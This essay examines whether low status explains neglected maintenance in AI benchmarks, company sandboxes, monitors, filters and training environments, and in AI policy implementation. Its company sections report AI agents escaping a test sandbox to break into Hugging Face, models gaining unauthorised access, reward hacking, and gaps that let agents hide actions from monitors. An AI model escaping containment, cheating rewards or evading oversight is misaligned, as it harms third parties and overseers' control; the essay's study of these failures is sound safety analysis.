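An influential 2021 study by Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google, *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, attributed similar problems to incentives. It was based on interviews with 53 people building AI systems for uses such as health care and conservation in India, the United States and parts of Africa. Of the 53, 92 percent had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with data causes trouble much later, and 45.3 percent had experienced two or more. Interviewees said that people got recognition for building models but not for preparing data.

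But prestige was a smaller part of the paper's explanation than the title suggests. Conflicting rewards, which include poor incentives for the workers who collect data, contributed to cascades for 32.1 percent of interviewees. More interviewees had cascades because real-world conditions differed from their data (54.7 percent) or because they didn't know enough about the field they were working in (43.4 percent). The study also predates today's language models and covers practical projects, so it can't show why a benchmark for leading AI models went uncorrected.

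Stronger models are a good rival explanation. When models fail most problems, a broken problem looks like a hard one. Suppose 82 of 500 problems are broken, so no model can pass them. A model that solves a fifth of the sound problems fails 416, and about 20 percent of those are broken. A later model that solves nine-tenths of the sound problems fails only 124, and 66 percent of those are broken. The same audit of failed problems would find over three times as many faults per problem checked with the later model.

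This fits OpenAI's choice to audit problems that models often failed. It also suggests that waiting can be sensible, because checking takes less work as models improve, though stronger models weren't necessary to find faults. In 2024, when OpenAI's GPT-4o could solve only about a third of SWE-bench Verified, the developers OpenAI hired found faults by reading the problems. In September 2025, five months before OpenAI's audit, Arcadia Impact also mentioned problems with the quality of SWE-bench's data, but didn't specify them.

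Secrecy is a better explanation for FrontierMath. Epoch keeps most of the problems private so that companies can't train models on them, but this also means that few outsiders can check the answers. Anyone can inspect SWE-bench, but its problems ended up in training data.

Correcting a test also creates work for other people, because earlier scores lose much of their value until someone reruns the old models. Researchers may reasonably put up with a small fault for a year to keep their results comparable. That reason can't justify leaving an error in 42 percent of problems, but it could explain why people don't investigate minor doubts.

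Money and commercial interest also affect who maintains a test. AISI's contractors had to divide limited time between reviews and repairs, whereas OpenAI could pay for an audit. OpenAI also had a reason to do one, since a company whose scores have stopped rising will want to know whether the benchmark is at fault. The organisation that released the test corrected it in three of the four cases in the table. That organisation knows the test best and has a reputation to protect, but if others rely on it, errors may go uncorrected once it loses interest.

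Low status probably does make some of these faults last longer, but none of the four cases isolates it.

### Whose name goes on the work

Repairs can bring plenty of credit when they look like new work, as the priority rule predicts. SWE-bench Verified became better known than many original benchmarks. METR gave its revised time horizons a new version number, and Epoch later released a second version of FrontierMath. But after the 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI advised people to stop using the benchmark. Replacing it may well be better than repairing it a second time, because models have already seen many of its problems.

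Routine maintenance is harder to see in the published record. The November 2026 release of Inspect Evals lists "UK AI Security Institute" as its author, although Generality Labs maintains it. The 2025 paper likewise credits the software to three institutions. The paper's authors are Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, who ran the project, and its acknowledgements thank four other people who served as maintainers and project managers. One of them, Matt Fisher, had been the main senior engineer since January 2025. This isn't necessarily unfair, since authorship normally goes to the people who write a paper, but his name won't appear in citations of either the paper or the software.

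The project does record contributors' names elsewhere. Each evaluation has a file listing them, and a public changelog links each version change to its pull request. Fisher started as a volunteer in July 2024 and had paid work on the project six months later, so a record of contributions can lead to a job. The rule about approved contributors may make this harder for newcomers.

The framework's developers have had warmer public recognition. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, said in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that it was "genuinely impressed" by Allaire's team, which answered complex questions within hours and sometimes added a feature by the next morning. This praise is as much for responsiveness as for invention, and it comes from close colleagues who depended on the software.

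Some engineers may even prefer maintenance. In *Fit testing AI benchmarking*, an app developer trying out different kinds of work writes that he enjoyed contributing an evaluation but thought creating one was probably among the easier tasks. Maintaining a framework looked more interesting to him, though he was new to the field and hadn't done that job.

Researchers may be able to use the register to test whether credit affects upkeep. Its entries can name each evaluation's maintainers, whom the reviewer must contact before accepting a change. In a year or two, someone could check whether the listed tests with a named maintainer are more likely to still run than the rest. Authors who volunteer their names may be more conscientious to begin with, so the fairest comparison would follow the same authors before and after they start receiving credit for repairs.

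## Test environments and safeguards at AI companies

AI companies also run tests that outsiders can't download, and they maintain the filters and monitors around their own models. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had gained access to other organisations' computers without permission. Their accounts describe useful maintenance that nobody had done, which raises the question of whether low status was the reason.

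### The daily work

Companies test models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where a model can run programs without affecting anything outside. Someone has to decide which outside connections to allow for each sandbox, and each one has to be checked. A hacking test may need none, but a coding test may need a way to install software.

Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its models for hacking ability to verify the sandbox's settings before every evaluation and to tell the model which targets are off limits (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 31 August 2026). It also asks them to confirm that the task can be solved, because a model with an impossible task often looks for another way to finish it.

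Staff also have to check the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did. A large evaluation produces far too many for people to read, so software flags suspicious ones and a person decides what to do. If the model does something prohibited in one run in 1,000, and the software catches 95 percent of those runs but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones, more than nine in ten flags will be false alarms. A reviewer who has just dismissed fifty false alarms may well dismiss a real violation.

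Access permissions need regular attention because people change jobs and old services stay connected. In spring 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to customer data and to its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also retired old configurations and shared services.

Companies have to extend the filters on released models to each new product and group of users, and track how often those filters refuse harmless requests. A filter that blocks one harmless question in 200 refuses 5,000 of every million, but loosening it may let more dangerous requests through. Outside bodies do some of the testing. After UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Anthropic's safeguards, Anthropic publicly thanked their technical teams and wrote that their work had "materially improved" its security.

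Using AI models in new ways can expose new faults. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing tests hadn't covered, so OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations and monitoring before restoring access.

### Warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym on recent and unreleased models. It had deliberately turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. AI agents escaped the sandbox and broke into the systems of the dataset host Hugging Face, largely to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises what happened, and a longer OpenAI technical report gives the dates when staff noticed something wrong.

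| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | Leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Responders to an outage found that agents had taken control of a shared service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
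| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI stopped the test and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

By 8 July agents had internet access again, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI conceded in its summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but wrote "could have" in its technical report.

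The June failure seems to have resulted more from knowledge staying with one group of responders than from low status. If low status had caused it, one would expect junior staff to have raised the alarm and senior people to have ignored them, but the on-call staff themselves advised against stopping. The knowledge that Jackson credits to repairers helps only if they pass it on to whoever can stop the test.

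OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The company used it on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident. Still, the failure to monitor these tests is good evidence that important work went undone, because the company was already using the software elsewhere.

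Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring system adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it watches. A company might reasonably have skipped monitoring to save that money on tests it believed were securely isolated.

ExploitGym's creators had warned that some of the test's tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898. These tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Impossible tasks, like faulty benchmark problems, can be mistaken for hard ones. Even without knowing which tasks were impossible, staff could have told the agents to stop after a certain amount of effort.

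### The open connection at Anthropic

Anthropic began checking its own transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure, and on 30 July it reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests run by an outside organisation. The models had been told they had no internet access, but someone had left it open by mistake. On 4 August, UK AISI reported a separate case in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions after AISI had deliberately given it internet access.

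Anthropic conceded that it had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it used software to review a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling easily misses rare events. If a serious problem appears in three transcripts and a company reviews a random 5 percent of all its transcripts, the chance that it reviews at least one of the three is about 14 percent.

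The earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for roughly three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from US Representative Casar's office. The letter is hostile, and its conclusion that Anthropic's systems might never have caught the incidents is an inference, but its dates come from Anthropic's own reply. Anthropic started its review on 23 July and published the results a week later, so it could apparently have found the incidents much earlier if it had looked.

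Better maintenance would have closed the connection, but it would not have explained why the models misused it. Anthropic thinks that the models ignored evidence that the systems were real, and that they were too willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In its later assessment, Anthropic wrote that pre-release auditing had not revealed any sign of misalignment this severe. Anthropic has since added tests for such misalignment, including a deliberately misconfigured task with no permitted solution. Designing a test like that is new research, so the incidents are evidence of gaps in both maintenance and research.

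A longer lapse affected filters rather than sandboxes. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that sort requests by type, to block help with biological weapons. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web) reports that these classifiers did not run on 133 million conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, or about 400,000 a day. A security blogger pointed out in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) that the company had not noticed the gap earlier.

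Comparing the number of conversations that went through the filters each day with the total would probably have revealed this gap within days. This check is dull and could easily have been nobody's job. The company had done the inventive part, since the filters worked for other users, but it failed to confirm that they covered everyone.

### Training environments that outgrew their reviewers

The clearest account of maintenance falling behind concerns training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks in environments built for training and receives rewards for success. If a fault in an environment lets the model earn rewards by cheating, known as reward hacking, training reinforces the cheating.

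Anthropic had been building tools to catch faults in environments since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose tendency to cheat the company noticed only late in training. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on another model after seeing signs of reward hacking. By spring, engineers were producing new environments faster than the company could check them. A person had to judge each environment the software flagged, and faults accumulated.

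Suppose, hypothetically, that engineers build 200 environments a week, software flags a tenth of them, and reviewers can settle 15 flags a week. The backlog grows by five flags a week. If engineers build 50% more environments and reviewers still settle 15 flags a week, the backlog grows by 15 a week, three times as fast.

Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach them to hide their thinking. It traced the mistake to several misconfigurations and found other problems caused by a buildup of messy code. In April it stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use. Reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments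 in training longer than necessary.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where models had cheated or could have, to find out what effects these faults can have. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, and it would give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did not behave as badly.

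The experiment is fairly strong evidence that repairing environments matters, and it offers a way to measure the otherwise invisible effects of prevention. However, all 80 environments were faulty, a much higher share than in ordinary training, and Anthropic ran the experiment on its own models. Anthropic suspects that its repairs prevented worse incidents. A more convincing test would compare otherwise identical models trained with 0, 5 and 10 percent faulty environments.

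### Pauses and reassignments

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team directed a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defences. This took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also temporarily moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had returned by early summer.

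The transfer of the 150 engineers began more than three months before Anthropic disclosed the summer's incidents, although ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented it as a response to them. OpenAI did redirect staff to security, safety and alignment after its incident, but its August post doesn't give the number.

Both companies also stopped some work altogether:

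| Company | What it paused or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to production training environments | About a month, from April |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models | After the July incidents, resuming by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Training in higher-risk environments | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
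| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of new advanced models | Six weeks |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's August pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. Anthropic said its six-week delay was unrelated to any security incident, according to the Greek business site InfoCom (2026).

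OpenAI paused frontier model training for 11 days after a research model exploited a configuration error in September to get limited internet access. By then, the company had spent about two months strengthening its sandboxes, at what it called significant cost and delay to its research. Its agents then tried to escape from the improved environments and found more unknown flaws, as well as misconfigurations in services that OpenAI runs itself, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

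The April effort at Anthropic is the best evidence here that managers can prioritize maintenance before a public failure. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* also lists security and safeguards alongside alignment and policy as main areas for improvement, and Anthropic expects many of the roadmap's goals to need people from several departments. This counts against the idea that the company simply looked down on protective work.

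But managers can make this work a priority without colleagues respecting the people who do it. Engineers may accept a three-month transfer because the company needs it and still believe that building new models is what advances a career. Much of the work also involved building new safeguards, such as isolation and controls, which will need maintenance after the engineers who built them return to product work. Anthropic wrote that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, where the July incidents happened.

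A temporary transfer of staff can still make sense. A company with a large backlog may need 150 people to clear it but only 20 to stop it from building up again. If the backlog returned within a year, the permanent team was probably too small. Attention to maintenance may also fade, as it seems to have done with flood protection in New Orleans, so staffing in late 2027 would be better evidence of the status of maintenance work than staffing in August 2026.

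### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given setting. The idea comes from industries where failures can kill people, such as aviation and nuclear power. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as they are for aircraft.

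A safety case requires conceptual research to work out which facts would make a training run acceptably safe, and maintenance to keep checking that those facts are still true. For example, an argument that relies on a sandbox having no internet connection fails as soon as someone adds one. OpenAI's technical report similarly warns that, for security in general, confirming once that a system is secure isn't enough, because gaps appear through human error or through several unrelated changes over days or weeks.

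The guidelines include a lot of routine work. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, this includes manual checks of training data, unalterable records of agents' activity, and urgent alerts that reach someone on call and can pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they wouldn't apply to filters on products that customers already use.

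OpenAI wants several senior managers to review each safety case and any one of them to be able to veto the run, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome. The managers in charge of training would answer for the safety case and for incident response in their performance reviews. This would give the people who assign staff a personal reason to pay for upkeep, a reason Summers thought politicians lacked. It could also reward managers for a persuasive document. An engineer who keeps a sandbox sealed would benefit only if the managers passed on some of the credit.

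By 18 November 2026, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced a safety case process and required a safety review before a model moved from one stage to the next. It was also using teams of its strongest models to continually try to escape from its sandboxes. OpenAI wrote that these requirements slow its releases.

Outside checks suggest that much still needs repair. On 22 October, METR and the non-profit Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found in a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

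### Other causes of the failures

These accounts show that the companies left some important maintenance undone. They are much weaker evidence that low status was the cause, because several other explanations fit them at least as well.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both acted in haste. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after taking a compromised service offline, before its leaders understood what the agents had been doing. Anthropic added training environments faster than it expanded its means of checking them. Both cases resemble Repenning and Sterman's capability trap. Competition adds to the pressure. According to InfoCom, OpenAI said that its pause put it at a disadvantage and that it couldn't know whether other companies applied comparable standards. OpenAI was arguing for shared standards at the time, but any firm that pauses to make repairs while its rivals carry on faces this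 problem.

The models had also acquired new abilities. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. OpenAI described the attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. Even a well-staffed maintenance team might have prepared for one misbehaving model but not for hundreds sharing what they had learned. New abilities are a weaker explanation for Anthropic's July incidents and OpenAI's September one, because an open connection and a configuration error are ordinary faults that a routine check can find.

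Maintenance can go undone when neither of two groups is clearly responsible for it, even if both value it. Responsibility was unclear at both companies. Anthropic asked outside testers to commit to a common set of practices only after the incidents, which suggests that nobody had decided beforehand who should verify the connection. OpenAI plans to specify which teams must respond to misbehaving models and who can stop a test.

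Repairs can be delayed because nobody realises they are important, however much prestige maintainers have. While testing its new defences, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had already corrected the cause in their source code in February 2026, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they hadn't released a new version, so users went on running the faulty one for months.

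OpenAI's September incident is particularly hard to explain by the status of maintenance work. The company's leaders were probably paying more attention to containment that month than ever before, and a configuration error still got through. Status may have contributed to the earlier failures, for example if engineers who could have extended the monitoring preferred to build something new. Neither company's account describes such a choice, but the companies wrote these accounts themselves, and blaming unknown flaws and surprisingly capable models is less embarrassing than admitting that too few people were doing the work.

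### What staffing and promotion records would decide

The companies could settle much of this with records they probably already have. They could start by counting how many people configured sandboxes, reviewed transcripts and maintained monitors each month from early 2025, and how many tests and training environments there were. If the number of environments had grown fivefold while the number of reviewers only doubled, that would be good evidence of too little maintenance, but it wouldn't explain the shortage.

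Staffing requests would help explain a shortage of reviewers. If team leaders asked for more reviewers and executives refused, the cause was the budget or the executives' priorities. If executives approved the posts at the same pay and grade as research jobs but nobody took them, people were avoiding the work. Interviews with those who declined could show whether the reason was low prestige or something else, such as having to answer alerts at night.

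Promotion records could show whether the companies reward maintenance less than research. The fairest comparison would be between people who started at the same grade with similar experience. Detecting a small difference would require a large sample. If 30 percent of researchers and 20 percent of maintainers were promoted within two years, an analyst would need about 290 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 40 and 20 percent, about 80 in each group would be enough. One company may not have that many maintainers, so several companies might have to pool their records.

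Anthropic could make a more direct comparison by studying the 150 engineers it transferred to security, reliability or privacy. It could check how many asked to stay after their teams met the criteria for leaving, and whether it let them. It could also compare their promotions over the next two years with those of similar engineers who had stayed on products throughout. If managers chose whom to transfer mainly based on which projects could wait, the two groups should be fairly similar to begin with.

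## Policy ideas and the work of carrying them out

A company can start maintaining a safeguard as soon as a manager assigns someone to it, but a government usually needs a law first, then technical rules, an office and staff. Some people in AI governance, which covers laws, standards and company rules for AI, say their field produces many more ideas than anyone carries out.

### From a paper to an inspection

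Compute monitoring is a policy idea in which governments track large clusters of AI chips so that they know who is training the most powerful models. In a 2023 paper, Yonadav Shavit considered how often inspectors would need to check the chips. In 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require that, within six months of passage, export-controlled chips have a way to verify their location. Someone would still have to decide how the verification works, who inspects the chips and how to punish owners who refuse.

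| Step | What someone has to do | Whose name usually goes on it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Argue that governments should track advanced chips | The paper's authors |
| Statutory text | Choose the department, powers and penalties | The politicians who introduce the bill |
| Sponsorship and passage | Find votes and negotiate amendments | The same politicians |
| Technical standard | Specify how a chip proves where it is | The standards body |
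| Staffed regulator | Hire and train inspectors | The agency, and perhaps its head |
| Inspection | Check chips and records | The agency |
| Revision | Change the rules when new chips make them obsolete | The agency, or the sponsor of a new bill |

Of the work that goes into a policy, only the proposal reliably gives a researcher a publication. Politicians get plenty of credit for sponsoring a law, but mostly from voters and colleagues. An inspector who finds a serious violation may be promoted for it, but other researchers probably won't learn the inspector's name.

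The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small advocacy group in Washington that closed in 2025, got public credit for only some of its work. Three congressional offices named it in press releases about bills it had endorsed. In three cases, offices also accepted its edits to draft bills, one of which gave a safety office more powers. The edits probably mattered more than the endorsements, but readers of the bills can't tell who suggested them.

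Drafting can also reveal problems that a researcher might miss. CAIP wrote a model law that would create a federal office for AI safety, and congressional staff often asked which department should run it. CAIP's staff studied the Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments and talked to employees of NIST, the federal standards agency. They learned that NIST doesn't regulate companies and didn't want to start, so they concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new office. Senator Mitt Romney also proposed a new office there in December 2024.

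Passing a law may take less time than putting it into practice. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (May 2025), CAIP's director Jason Green-Lowe estimated that Congress would take at least six to nine months to pass a bill with passionate support from both parties. An agency would then spend several months hiring staff and several more writing regulations, and companies would get a few months to comply. He thought a bill introduced that month might produce effective regulations by October 2027, 29 months later. At least 20 of those months would come after the vote.

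### How many people work on policy

In the fourth of seven essays in his series *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe argues that the field should move money and people from research to advocacy, by which he means persuading politicians and other decision-makers to act. He estimated that US AI governance had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

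He got these figures from organisations' websites and LinkedIn, mostly by looking at job titles. He counted a "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "communications director" as an advocate, and he classified managers and support staff by what their organisations did. He left out technical alignment researchers, people who recruit or raise money for the field, and most professors. He didn't publish the list, because some of the groups on it prefer to keep a low profile, but he offered to show it to people with specific questions.

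Green-Lowe's exclusions affect the ratio of researchers to advocates, but not enough to reverse it. He left out CAIP's ten staff because they were likely to lose their jobs. Counting them all as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1. He also left out three British organisations with 64 research posts between them, although much of their work applies to American policy. Including those posts would raise the ratio to 4.8. Some researchers also brief politicians, but after making what he considered a generous allowance for this, he still got a ratio of nearly three to one.

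A more serious limitation is that he left out government employees, because they aren't supposed to campaign for particular policies. The count therefore compares people who study policy with people who promote it, and omits nearly everyone who would carry it out. CAIP estimated that the policies it supported would cost the government around $60 million a year. If an employee costs $200,000 including overheads, that would pay for 300 people, more than all the researchers and advocates Green-Lowe counted.

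Green-Lowe had a stake in this argument. The series began as an appeal for donations to CAIP, which most large AI safety funders had declined to fund, and he was asking those funders to spend more on groups like his. But the count uses public information, so anyone who doubts it could repeat it in a few hours.

He explains why the ratio matters by comparing researchers to surveyors on a building site. One surveyor can make a thousand carpenters more productive, but a site with one carpenter and five surveyors won't produce many houses. In a simple model, results are proportional to A × R^b, where A is the number of advocates, R is the number of researchers, and b measures how much research helps each advocate. For a fixed total number of people, the best ratio of researchers to advocates is b to 1. If each extra researcher helps less than the one before, b is below 1 and advocates should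 outnumber researchers. With b at 0.5, for example, the 258 people he counted should include about 172 advocates and 86 researchers. A ratio of 3.6 researchers per advocate would be right only if doubling the number of researchers made every advocate about 12 times as effective, which is hard to believe.

Green-Lowe's argument is most open to challenge where the model assumes that research only helps today's advocates. A paper can persuade an AI company directly, and advocates can use it for years. It can also stop them from promoting a harmful law, in which case adding more advocates instead would have made things worse.

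### Proposals that nobody had drafted

Green-Lowe also listed eleven policies that he called orphaned, because researchers had proposed them but, as far as he knew, nobody had worked them out in enough detail for a government or company to adopt. Four of them show what he thought was missing:

| Idea | Where it came from | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies share extreme profits with the public | The think tank GovAI, 2020 | Wording for a company's charter or bylaws |
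| Companies may discuss safety standards without breaking competition law | The legal research group LawAI, 2021 | A waiver for the Justice Department to sign |
| Developers must carry insurance | Several researchers | Minimum cover, deductibles and exclusions |
| A crisis hotline for AI incidents | Lawfare and Brookings, 2024 | Who answers it, and what to do if China doesn't |

An undrafted proposal can also contain a number that nobody has checked. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested banning autonomous weapons that weigh less than 400 grams, to prevent swarms of small machines that hunt people. Green-Lowe suspected that the figure came from an 1868 declaration on exploding musket balls. He objected that someone might build a 300-gram weapon, but his example was mistaken, because the ban would cover that weapon and would not cover one weighing 450 grams.

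One commenter replied that a field should propose many more policies than it drafts, because most ideas are impractical or harmful. The commenter, who had no professional experience of policy, judged only four of the eleven to be clearly good, and thought one of those wasn't urgent. The commenter was unsure, for instance, whether insurance rules would do more good than harm, since insured companies might take more risks.

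Green-Lowe answered that he objected to the field spending five or ten times as much time proposing ideas as drafting bills, since an idea should take much less work than a bill. He didn't mind it proposing five or ten times as many ideas as it drafted. Comparing the time spent is a better test of neglect than counting undrafted ideas. If three of the eleven ideas are good and urgent, the field needs people to draft three bills, and leaving the other eight undrafted isn't neglect.

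Political leaders can later take up ideas on such a list. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI safety channel between their countries, according to CBS News. But officials still have to staff the channel and decide which incidents justify using it.

### The EU's high-risk rules

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, so its experience is a better guide to what happens after politicians agree. The act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include stand-alone systems, such as software that sorts job applications, and parts of products such as medical devices. Their developers must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. The act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, so what happens to the high-risk rules is better evidence about implementing AI law than about alignment.

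The rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before then, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the act. The stand-alone rules now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and the rules for AI in products apply from 2 August 2028.

Missing technical standards were a large part of the reason for the delay. The act sets general requirements, and European standards bodies write the details, such as how a company should test a system or document its risks. A company that follows an approved standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the law. Without one, it has to work out for itself what the law requires, and the regulator may disagree. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, an explanation by the standards body Danish Standards, reports that lawmakers postponed the duties partly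 so that companies would have standards and guidelines first. The law firm Pinsent Masons similarly says the delay gives policymakers more time to produce standards, tools and guidance.

National governments were late as well. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that started the process, cited delays in the standards and in setting up national supervisors and the bodies that check products. A country without a supervisor can't have a full team of inspectors, so this is evidence that staffing was behind too. But it doesn't show how many people the authorities lacked, or whether governments had failed to create the posts or to fill them.

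The Commission originally wanted the start date to depend on the standards. Once it confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, the stand-alone rules would have applied six months later and the product rules 12 months later, according to *Digital omnibus on AI* by the law firm CMS. December 2027 and August 2028 were only the latest possible dates. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, made them fixed dates instead.

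If the standards had been ready on 1 December 2026, the Commission's plan would have brought in the stand-alone rules around the start of June 2027, six months earlier than the final law does. But companies help write technical standards, and under that plan a company that disliked the rules would have gained time by working slowly. Fixed dates remove that incentive, and they also mean the duties will begin in December 2027 even if the standards aren't finished, unless lawmakers postpone them again.

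Lawmakers had other motives. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the Council called the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union". A politician quoted in *AI Act*, a PubAffairs Bruxelles report on the deal in May, wanted to make it easier to build AI in Europe. The late standards may therefore have given some lawmakers a respectable reason for a delay they wanted anyway.

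Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The vote is a poor measure of support for the delay, because the package also banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, and some members may have voted for it mainly for that reason.

The postponement is good evidence that important follow-up work was late, because lawmakers changed the law partly for that reason. It is much weaker evidence about whether low status caused the delay. Standards usually appear under the name of the body that issues them, so their drafters get little public credit, which could discourage experts from taking part. But drafters also have to reach agreement among many companies and countries, which is slow even with plenty of good people. If low credit were the main problem,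 committees would probably have struggled to find members or lost them to research posts. If a committee had all its members and still spent years arguing, that would point to disagreement instead.

### New York and California

American states can start regulating sooner if they ask companies to report on their own safety measures, because companies can describe their tests before there is an agreed standard for them. New York's RAISE Act, one of the two state laws on catastrophic risk mentioned earlier, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers had to register from November 2026, according to WXXI News and the legal site Mondaq.

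A register is only a first step. New York could list every large developer by January and still have nobody able to tell whether a company's account of its tests is accurate. Suppose ten companies each send four long safety reports a year, and checking each report properly takes two people three weeks. That is 240 person-weeks a year, or about five full-time specialists, before anyone investigates an accident. Five people is a small office, but a state that hired one lawyer to maintain the register could do little more than file the reports.

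Outside auditors could do some of the checking, but they need oversight too. As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct. An agency that does this has to keep its register current and follow up complaints.

The state laws are also evidence that some people were turning proposals into law. The Secure AI Project, a small advocacy group, co-sponsored California's SB 53 and worked closely with the New York legislators behind the RAISE Act. Green-Lowe's essays were about Congress, where he had good reason to complain of slow progress, but within a year of the essays two large states had laws that needed people to administer them.

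### Other reasons for slow progress

Policies often fail because powerful people oppose them. California's governor vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. President Trump repealed President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required companies to report safety test results. A commenter on *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* argued that Biden's order had turned Republicans against policies they had been neutral about. Green-Lowe thought their opposition was fairly weak, and said that Republican staff he met in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks.

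Well-supported bills can also fail because of bad timing. In summer 2001 Congress was seriously considering a Patients' Bill of Rights, but after the attacks of 11 September it turned to national security and dropped the bill.

AI companies' lobbyists far outnumber the advocates. Green-Lowe counted 299 federal lobbyists at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI in 2024, more than five for each of his full-time advocates. Most of these lobbyists would have had jobs even without AI safety bills, since they also work on issues like copyright, electricity and privacy. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that 84 of 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Lobbying could explain weak laws and some delays even if every advocate and inspector were highly respected.

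Where people live matters more for advocacy than for research. Someone in London can write a useful paper about American law, but has to be in Washington to meet congressional staff every week. Most US federal civil-service jobs are also restricted to citizens, whereas a think tank can publish a foreigner's work. A field with many members outside the United States can therefore produce research on American policy more easily than it can staff an American regulator.

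Tax law also favours research. American charities that can receive tax-deductible donations may do only limited lobbying. Groups that lobby more can register under another part of the tax code, but their donors get no deduction, and many foundations can't give to them. A former CAIP employee estimated that 2.5 percent of AI safety funding, about $20 million a year, goes to direct advocacy, but thought the true share could be anywhere from 1 to 15 percent. Charities can still recommend specific policies in their research papers if they present the facts fully and fairly.

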